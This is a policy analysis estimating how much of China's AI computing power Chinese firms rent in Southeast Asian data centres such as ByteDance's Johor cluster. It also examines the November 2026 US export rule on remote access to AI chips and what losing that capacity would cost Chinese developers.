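Garcia Herrero finds that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand comes from Southeast Asia. Combined with the Institute for Progress figure, this gives the region's share of all Chinese AI computing power:

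23% × 2/3 ≈ 15%

With ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million, 15% is about 430,000 H100-equivalents. The answer depends heavily on both inputs.

| Share of China's computing rented abroad | If half is in Southeast Asia | If two-thirds is | If four-fifths is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (Institute for Progress, 2026) | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 32% (Institute for Progress, 2027) | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| 36% (ChinaTalk, central) | 18% | 24% | 29% |
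| 50% (ChinaTalk, high end) | 25% | 33% | 40% |

Each extra percentage point rented abroad adds two-thirds of a point to Southeast Asia's share. If 23% is rented abroad, moving ten percentage points of that rental from elsewhere into the region adds only 2.3 points. It is therefore more important to estimate the total amount rented accurately, and the evidence for that total is also weaker.

The two-thirds figure is plausible. Zakaria also found that Southeast Asian projects contribute the most to his remote total, partly because they have the newest chips. But Chinese companies also rent a lot elsewhere. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, or about 34,000 H100-equivalents, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has data centres in Finland. It has also rented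 Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, Data Center Dynamics reported. Garcia Herrero does not say whether she measures demand in megawatts, chips or money. The choice of unit could change the fraction, because a megawatt of ordinary cloud servers contains no AI chips.

Her best-known estimate is of a different quantity, the share of the region's data centres that serve or belong to Chinese firms. Based on known owners and tenants, she puts it at 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, it would be 63%, so tenants are unknown for about 31% of capacity. If Chinese firms used half of that capacity, the share would be nearly 48%. Malaysia and Thailand are already above 45% in the lower estimate.

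The count can also err in the other direction. A hall with a Chinese owner is "China-linked" even if an American company rents it.

Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, reports a similar finding from a New York Times analysis. Of 85 large data centres in the same four countries, at least 29 (34%) were built by companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. The Times counted buildings and Garcia Herrero counted capacity, so the two percentages could have differed more.

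Neither shows how many chips Chinese firms use. Converting 32% of capacity into H100-equivalents would require knowing how many megawatts each Chinese tenant actually uses, and with what equipment. Even data-centre capacity itself is hard to estimate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published figures for China differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is over 24,000 megawatts in China, against about 15,000 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region.

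### ByteDance and the other large tenants

Individual deals are another check on the 430,000 figure. The largest by far is for a cluster in Johor that Oracle operates and ByteDance uses. ChinaTalk treats the cluster's size as the biggest unknown in the remote total.

Erich Grunewald, who researches Chinese access to AI chips, used work by SemiAnalysis to suggest that this cluster might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. The B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would have about 625,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in total in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. That total includes legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips, but not rented ones.

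On these figures, one rented cluster in Malaysia would have 78% as much computing power as everything China was expected to acquire in a year. The comparison slightly overstates the cluster's relative size, because its operator built it up over more than one year. Grunewald estimated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models the size of Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at the same time. By that estimate, the Johor cluster could train four or five.

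| Tenant and operator | Reported chips | H100-equivalents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance with Oracle, Malaysia | 250,000 B300-equivalents | 625,000 | Forecast for summer 2026 |
| ByteDance with Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | Plan reported in March 2026 |
| Alibaba's Apex with Megaspeed, Malaysia | 17,900 GB300s | 45,000 | Recorded order, delivery unconfirmed |
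| Tencent with Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Future access reported in December 2026 |

These four deals come to about 767,000 H100-equivalents, well over the 430,000 in the worked example. If all the chips were installed, the region would supply more than a fifth of China's computing power, and the Institute for Progress figure of 23% for all foreign rentals would be too low. But none of the table's four figures is a confirmed count of running chips. The Oracle cluster accounts for most of the total, so if it had reached only half its forecast size, the sum would fall to about 450,000, close to the worked example.

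Accounts of even a well-reported deal can conflict. *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) describes ByteDance as already using the 36,000 chips at Aolani. AInauten's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, which draws on the same Wall Street Journal story, describes a plan to build the systems. The second account fits better with the project's planned cost of more than $2.5 billion.

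AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Tencent will get access to 6,000 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British cloud company. Nscale has about $3 billion in compute leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance.

ByteDance planned to grow further in the region. Garcia Herrero reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. That was 64% of the loan, so the total would be about $29.5 billion. At Aolani's cost per chip, that would pay for more than 400,000 B200s, although some of the money would presumably go on land and buildings.

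The list of known deals is surely incomplete. Small tenants attract less attention than ByteDance, and the Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Carnegie also finds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. These reservations can start before the chips arrive, so the contracts may overstate how much hardware is working.

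### Which models Chinese companies trained there

Several reports describe training in the region, but they contain few details. The Chinese engineers who took hard drives full of data to Malaysia in March 2025 were clearly there to train models, because answering chatbot questions doesn't require carrying that much data across a border. We can't tell from this episode how common such trips were.

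Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest developers, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models. This is strong evidence that both trained models in the region, but Carnegie does not identify the versions or specify whether whole training runs took place there or only some stages, such as experiments or fine-tuning.

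Only one named model has been publicly linked to the region, and the link is an accusation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) connects the claim to Kimi K3, the company's new model at the time. In the quoted parts of his post, Kratsios does not say that K3 was trained in Thailand, and "likely" suggests that he inferred what the chips were used for from Moonshot's access to them. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

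Moonshot may also have used restricted chips inside China. Bloomberg reported in November on documents that show it renting 32 servers with B300 chips there. The company disputes this, according to Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. With the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would provide only about 640 H100-equivalents. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, a run that these servers would take about six months to repeat. Moonshot must have had many more chips somewhere to train a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights.

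No company has published a list of the models it trained in Southeast Asia, the number of chips it used or the length of the runs.

### How much of the capacity goes into training

Several data-centre professionals told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise known in the industry as 外训内推, "train abroad, infer at home". Training needs the best chips, which are scarce in China, while inference can run on weaker ones, which are plentiful. Garcia Herrero likewise expects that losing the rented chips would mainly reduce China's training capacity.

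Zakaria came to the opposite conclusion, writing that Chinese companies probably cannot use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. Latency would be a problem for a single run split between Johor and Shanghai, but when the whole run happens inside one cluster, the traffic between chips stays in the building, and a delay of a fraction of a second on the connection to China hardly matters. A reader commenting on the article made much the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

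The reader's argument is more convincing and fits with what Caijing's sources said. It also helps explain the hard drives, since a company can choose which data to take. Tom's Hardware lists the drawbacks of renting for training as limited allocations, less freedom to customise the systems and sometimes a queue, but concludes that developers who rent enough chips may well train their models without much trouble.

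So large-scale training in the region is practical, and at least some companies do it. But most of the chips there may not be used for training. The main reason for doubt is ByteDance, the largest known tenant. It has hundreds of millions of TikTok users outside China, and Southeast Asia is a sensible place for the servers that rank their videos. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* links the company's growing chip budget to demand from TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and its cloud business, as well as language models.

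Recommendation is easy to overlook because it is neither a chatbot nor a frontier model. Epoch AI tries to exclude it from its estimates of the computing power of Meta's and Google's AI laboratories, but admits that the two are hard to separate. Corvino estimates that recommendation in China uses about 30,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or about 13% of all inference. Business customers account for the largest share of inference, about 21%. He also points out that recommendation often runs on specialised chips, so using a data centre full of GB300s for it would be expensive. Nobody outside ByteDance knows how the company divides its overseas chips among these uses.

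Corvino estimates that training alone takes about 298 million H100-hours a year for all of China, which is surprisingly low. He started with the figure for DeepSeek's V3 run and raised it by half, because he thinks Chinese companies understate their computing. He then assumed several runs a year at each of five large companies and fewer at smaller ones, and added failed runs, experiments and video models. The 36,000 chips planned at Aolani could do all of this in a little over six months if they worked at his rate of 80%.

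Either much of the rented capacity is used for something other than training, or Corvino's figure is too low, and probably both are true. V3 dates from late 2024, and developers now train larger models and run far more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Corvino kept training flat in his 2026 projections because he did not know whether it would rise or fall.

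His numbers can still show how the region might matter more for training than its 15% share of computing suggests. In his minimum installed base, training takes up 128,000 of 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 23%. (That this equals the Institute for Progress figure for renting abroad is a coincidence.) Suppose half the chips that Chinese firms rent in Southeast Asia are for training. Then the region's share of all Chinese training capacity is:

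15% × 50% ÷ 23% ≈ 33%

The share falls to about a sixth if only a quarter of the rented chips are used for training, and rises to about half if three-quarters are. If training takes up 40% of China's chips overall instead of 23%, the middle case falls from 33% to 19%.

The H100-equivalent probably understates the region's importance for training, too. It is based on the speed on a chip's data sheet, and Zakaria warns that nobody has independently shown how closely Huawei's chips match theirs. It also leaves out how easily thousands of chips work together. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weaker H20s, for example, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents but are very good at inference. They add a lot to China's capacity to run chatbots but much less to its capacity to train new ones. A large cluster of Blackwells in Johor adds more to training capacity, since few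 places in China could legally offer anything like it.

This evidence suggests that Southeast Asia supplied between a tenth and a third of China's AI computing power in 2026, and possibly a larger share of its capacity for training the most advanced models. The claim about training rests on what industry insiders told reporters and on the quality of the chips, because no tenant has published its usage. An operator's records of which jobs ran on which racks, and for how long, would show how much training a single cluster did. The Oracle cluster's records alone would remove much of the uncertainty about the region.

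## What the November 2026 rule requires

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives a data-centre operator in Johor a legal reason to work out how much computing power its Chinese tenants use, which it had little legal reason to do before. The rule creates two separate licence requirements. The end-use licence depends on whom a data centre serves, whatever country it is in. The destination licence depends on where the chips go, and covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A shipment can need both licences, one, or neither.

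In its press release, BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

It is also an "interim final" rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS may then change the details. The 132-page text uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term, so "SI chip" means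 AI chip.

### The end-use licence

A company needs an end-use licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered firm access to a "significant" volume of computing power. The rule also covers firms headquartered in Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. The access can be direct or indirect, so putting a reseller between the operator and the tenant should not remove the need for a licence.

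The BIS text covers data centres "wherever located" and applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Finland or Japan counts as much as one in Johor. Johnson misreads the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

The rule still controls chips, not computing as such. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises it as treating remote access as an export, which fairly describes its effect but not the law. The rule requires a licence to move a server to a place where somebody will rent it out. The law firm Wiley therefore concludes, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its 2009 position on cloud computing.

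The rule covers shipments to "overseas" data centres, and a chip that Oracle buys for a data centre in Texas is never exported. On that reading, ByteDance could keep renting Nvidia chips inside the United States, as it has done before, without anyone needing this licence.

The rule applies well beyond the United States. A Taiwanese factory makes most of Nvidia's chips, but the US government claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and Morrison Foerster point out that the rule keeps this claim worldwide for advanced chips. Foreign products are normally exempt from US export rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, but sellers cannot use that exemption here. A server maker in Taiwan that puts Nvidia chips into its own machines needs the licence just as Nvidia would.

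### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

For the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips, so a tenant would exceed it with the 42nd eight-chip server. Five of the GB300 racks that Megaspeed ordered would also exceed the limit.

The threshold is very low for a large Chinese developer. Tencent's planned 6,000 chips in Indonesia are about 20 times the threshold, and the racks that Alibaba's subsidiary Apex apparently reserved are about 60 times. The Oracle cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor would be more than 800 times the threshold if it has grown as forecast.

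What a cluster just under the threshold can train takes a little arithmetic. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a typical sort of figure for training. Together they perform:

758 × 989 trillion × 40% ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. A small model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of data therefore needs:

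6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

The cluster could do that in just over three days. It could also adapt an open model to a company's needs or run dozens of copies of a large one for users.

Training DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, would occupy the cluster for about five months. The threshold limits the number of chips but not how long a tenant can keep them, so in two years it could repeat the V3 run four or five times. But V3 dates from late 2024, and a cluster this size could not practically train today's leading models. Grunewald estimates that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train six models the size of Grok 4 at once, which implies about 133,000 H100-equivalents for each, or roughly 175 times the threshold. A run that takes three months on a cluster that large would take more than 40 years on 758 H100s.

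The limit seems low enough to stop anyone from training a frontier model on one unlicensed cluster, yet most ordinary business customers would probably stay under it. A Chinese airline with a few servers in Singapore, for example, is far below the limit.

### Adding up sites and tenants

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading one tenant over several linked sites. If an operator gives a Chinese tenant 400 H100s in Johor and 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam, each site is well below the threshold. But if the operator runs the two sites as one system, the tenant has 800 H100s and the operator's suppliers need a licence.

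A tenant could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. No single rental would exceed the threshold, but the tenant would have 7,000 chips. Chips spread across ten operators are poorly suited to training one large model, but they could serve large numbers of chatbot users. If the tenant connected the ten clusters itself, they might count as linked, though the operators probably couldn't tell.

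It is less clear how to count several Chinese tenants in the same hall. Wiley's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese firms rent 200 H100s each, none is close to the threshold on its own, but together they exceed it with 1,000. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in explaining the rule, so a cautious operator will add its Chinese tenants together. Morrison Foerster regard the threshold and how to aggregate computing power as key subjects for companies' comments.

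### Knowledge, and what happens when the tenant changes

The seller needs the end-use licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. US export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that a use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A server maker that sells 249 racks to a young cloud company and deliberately avoids asking who will use them could therefore be as liable as one that has seen the tenant's contract.

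BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in China owns or controls part of them, even through other companies. That goes further than the licence test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A 20% Chinese shareholder doesn't make a Singapore company Chinese-headquartered, but the company's supplier is still supposed to find out about the shareholder. Tracing ownership can be difficult, as the uncertainty over Megaspeed's owners shows.

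The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 B200s for local customers, finds too little demand, and offers the data hall to Alibaba instead. The original shipment was lawful, but US export law can treat a change of use inside a country as a transfer, and this transfer needs an end-use licence. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another company, must get the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, operators could have bought the chips first and looked for Chinese tenants afterwards.

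BIS reviews applications for the end-use licence case by case. This is milder than the presumption of denial that Chinese-headquartered firms face when they try to buy advanced chips outside China. BIS would probably refuse to let ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary buy 5,000 B200s, but it might let an American or Malaysian company install the same chips in the same data hall and rent them to ByteDance. The difference makes some sense because an operator can cut off a tenant's access.

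Nobody outside the government knows how generous BIS will be. Its January policy on H200 sales to China, which also uses case-by-case review, gives some idea of what BIS may ask for. According to the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" procedures for checking its customers and preventing unauthorised remote access. BIS could easily ask a data centre in Johor for the same procedures.

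### The destination licence

The destination licence is simpler and affects many more companies. Unless an exemption applies, anyone who sends advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs one, whoever the customer is, even if it is a data centre that has never had a Chinese tenant. A Malaysian company that sells its used Nvidia servers to another Malaysian company also needs a licence.

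The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries with a high risk of diversion after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. If servers start going through another country instead of Malaysia, Washington can extend the list quickly.

The main exemption is for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers need no destination licence as long as they file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This covers chips for a Microsoft data hall in Johor but not for one run by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. Companies from allied countries do not qualify either. Nscale, for example, is British, so new chips for its Indonesian site would need a destination licence even if Tencent were not going to use them.

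In the same rule, BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the older licence requirements for places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. This removes the provision that had caused so much confusion about Chinese subsidiaries. It also removes the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, so BIS controls the hardware but not the models trained on it.

The other change affects chip factories, which must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS now gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country subject to a chip licence requirement. The aim is to stop firms from having restricted chips made to order in third countries. The change could also hinder law-abiding chip designers in Singapore, which now faces that requirement.

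### Three cases

An American cloud company in Johor might want 5,000 new B200s to rent to ByteDance for training. It would need no destination licence, because its parent is American and its supplier files the reports. But the supplier would need an end-use licence, which the American exemption doesn't cover, because 5,000 B200s come to 15 times the threshold. If the company rented ByteDance only 200 B200s, and ByteDance had nothing else in that data centre or any linked to it, nobody would need either licence.

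The end-use licence doesn't apply when a Malaysian operator buys 100 B200s to help a local bank detect fraud, because no Chinese firm is involved and the order is small. But the supplier still needs a destination licence, which would not be needed if a US-owned competitor in Malaysia bought the same chips for the same bank. If the operator already has suitable chips, it can serve the bank without making a purchase that requires a licence.

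The last example is a Chinese online retailer that rents 1,000 B200s to recommend products to shoppers. That is three times the threshold, but BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the end-use licence. The exemption does not cover the destination licence, so a Malaysian operator would still need one for new chips. If the retailer tried to buy the chips itself, the 2023 requirement and the presumption of denial would apply.

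| Arrangement in Johor, with new chips | Destination licence | End-use licence |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud rents 5,000 B200s to ByteDance for training | No, with reports | Yes |
| American cloud rents 200 B200s to ByteDance | No, with reports | No |
| Malaysian operator serves a local bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator rents 1,000 B200s to a Chinese retailer for recommendations | Yes | No |
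| The same retailer uses the 1,000 B200s to train a chatbot | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows involve the same hall, the same chips and the same customer. Only the software differs.

### Chips that are already there

The rule is weaker for existing clusters. A data centre that was already supplying a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Suppliers of chips already in transit on 19 November have a separate 30-day period. AIAIAI.FYI lists the end date as 21 December, presumably because the thirtieth day is a Saturday.

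The penalty that BIS spells out for an operator that misses the February deadline is that it will "face future export restrictions", which would cut it off from American technology. This is unusual, because an ordinary licence rule makes it an offence to ship without a licence. Here the chips arrived long ago and may not move again. BIS may have chosen the wording because it doubts that it can punish an operator merely for continuing to run them.

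That would be serious for most operators, which need replacement parts and will want newer chips in a few years. A company that already has all the hardware it needs, and a Chinese tenant with five years left on its contract, has less to fear and might take the risk. But its landlord, banks and other customers might not let it, particularly after BIS showed with Megaspeed how quickly it can blacklist an operator and its affiliates.

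### Whether the old deals were legal

Operators also face risk over chips deployed before November, because the rule makes assertions about those deployments that Morrison Foerster warns are "contestable". If BIS decides that some of those chips needed a licence all along, the 90-day period will not protect the companies that shipped them.

Companies other than the shippers could also be liable, because US export law forbids anyone to use, sell, finance or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. An operator that applies for a licence by February must also tell BIS what it has been supplying to its Chinese tenants. BIS could use the application as evidence if it considers the earlier arrangement illegal.

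For ordinary rental, BIS's position would be hard to defend. Its 2009 opinion put cloud computing outside the export rules. As late as August 2026, when BIS was studying the rentals, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described them as legal. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which implies that the existing ones did not cover rental. If they had, BIS would have had little need to give the operators another 90 days.

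BIS would have a better case against deals like some of those between Megaspeed and Apex, in which the operator seems to have bought particular racks for one Chinese customer. A court may eventually have to decide which deals the rule covers.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS justifies the exemption by saying that recommender systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. That is reasonable up to a point. A program that ranks videos is of little use for designing missiles, and without the exemption ByteDance would need licences to run TikTok in much of the world.

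The same B200 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and the building, electricity bill and customs papers would not reveal the switch. The operator may not see it either, unless its contract lets it monitor what the tenant runs. Some newer recommender systems also use the same type of model as chatbots, so even an honest tenant might be unsure which category a project falls into.

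A cluster's size is a rough check on a claim that it only recommends videos. Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that all recommendation in China keeps about 30,000 H100-equivalents busy, which means roughly 55,000 installed if they are busy 55% of the time. TikTok's foreign audience might require several times as many, but that still would not fill the 625,000 H100-equivalents forecast for the Oracle site in Johor. BIS could reasonably reject the claim for a cluster of that size, but would have much more trouble rejecting it for one of 20,000 chips.

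### Penalties for governments

BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. These countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The threat's reach depends largely on what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and Malaysia does not make data centres disclose their end users. Both policies are older than the rule, but a hostile official in Washington could treat either as tolerating evasion. The threat gives governments in the region a reason to help enforce a US rule, but it is blunt, because import restrictions would also hurt exporters with no connection to data centres.

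### The Remote Access Security Act and the trade talks

Congress has been working on a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add explicit power over foreigners' remote use of American technology to the Commerce Department's existing power over exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It was still pending in early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

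The Act would go further than the November rule by giving BIS power over access itself, so BIS would not have to wait for a chip to move or change its use. It could order an operator to stop serving a tenant on chips installed years ago and deal with Chinese firms that rent inside the United States. The 2009 opinion would lose most of its importance. But the Act would mainly grant authority, and the administration would still decide how much of it to use.

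That discretion means the rule could become a bargaining chip with Beijing. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It could suspend the November 2026 rule just as easily. Washington could also leave the rule in place and approve more licences, which would attract less attention. The suspicion that the rule will be used in bargaining is stronger because the Treasury helped write it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the trade talks with China in 2025.

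This is only an inference from how the rule works and who wrote it. BIS's press release gives national security as the reason and does not mention trade. Conceding the rule in a deal would also be politically awkward in the US after such a lopsided House vote, and Morrison Foerster note that people were already predicting intense congressional oversight when BIS issued it. Still, the possibility of a deal gives a Chinese developer with a cluster in Johor a reason to apply for a licence and wait before moving out.

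## What losing this capacity would cost Chinese AI developers

The case for tighter controls is that Chinese developers need the chips they rent in Southeast Asia and cannot replace them soon, so without them they will train fewer or smaller models. The losses could begin on 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing clusters ends. BIS may approve many of the licences, and Garcia Herrero thinks much depends on talks between Washington and Beijing before their trade truce expires on 10 January. This section still considers the harshest outcome, in which Chinese companies lose every chip they rent in the region, because it shows the most that the controls could achieve there.

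### How badly developers need the rented chips

The best evidence concerns Moonshot. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

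These accounts come from insiders, who may have reasons to overstate or understate the damage. But they are consistent with Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, in which Yang, Asia bureau chief of the technology publication The Information, says DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on. If so, the two companies can't solve their shortage of computing power by raising more money.

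The delay at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, is weaker evidence. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but now aims for the end of the year, and that the new US restrictions could push the release into 2027. But the delay from November to the end of the year can hardly be due to the loss of existing clusters, since operators have until February to get licences.

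American companies have also started to block Chinese developers from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the chip rule and the distillation crackdown as combined pressure on Chinese developers. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to chips.

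People disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories' published research contains genuine innovations. If the committee is right, taking away the chips matters less than supporters of tighter controls assume, although a company still needs a large cluster to train a model on what it extracts.

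### Chinese chips

Huawei is the obvious replacement supplier. In its study of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents, but about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent abroad.

The total is misleading, though, because Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips need these stacks of memory chips, which sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The shortage has led Huawei to split its output among several products.

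| Huawei chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, no HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as half an H100, following Epoch AI's comparison, and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, so these chips are a poor substitute for a training cluster. The 910Cs depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. That would leave 120,000 H100-equivalents from chips with Chinese HBM, little more than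 a quarter of the roughly 430,000 that Chinese companies may be renting in Southeast Asia.

If ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor has reached its forecast size, it has as much computing power as 1.25 million Ascend 950s, more than the roughly 1.07 million Huawei will make this year. Chinese companies were already going to use most of Huawei's chips, so these can replace rented chips only if Huawei makes more than it otherwise would have.

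Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Kyle Chan reports that Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and Huawei's 950DT at 55% to 75% below the H100. If all of Cambricon's chips performed like the 590, they would add 125,000 to 225,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba has its own chip, the Zhenwu V900. But these companies compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, and they all compete with makers of phone and car chips for production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

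Chinese chips also cost more for the same computing power. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The two chips provide roughly equal memory bandwidth per dollar, so the cost disadvantage is smaller for some kinds of inference.

Software is another obstacle to using Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Some Chinese developers have since begun to train models on domestic chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but will train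 on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Those counts exaggerate the difference between the systems, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that may become congested. China's large domestic data centres are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

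### Licensed H200s

Licensed H200s would be a much better replacement because they run Nvidia's software and Chinese companies could install them in China. Each counts as one H100-equivalent, so replacing the region's chips would take about 430,000. At about $30,000 each, the price in Megaspeed's recorded orders, they would cost roughly $13 billion before the US government's 25% fee. ByteDance's planned $29.5 billion loan would more than cover that.

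Chinese developers have difficulty getting H200s. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, cites Reuters reports that officials repeatedly stalled, reviewed or narrowed H200 sales even after Washington had formally approved them. Many people in China also oppose relying on a chip that Washington can cut off again at any time. A developer therefore can't plan its next training run around H200s with much confidence.

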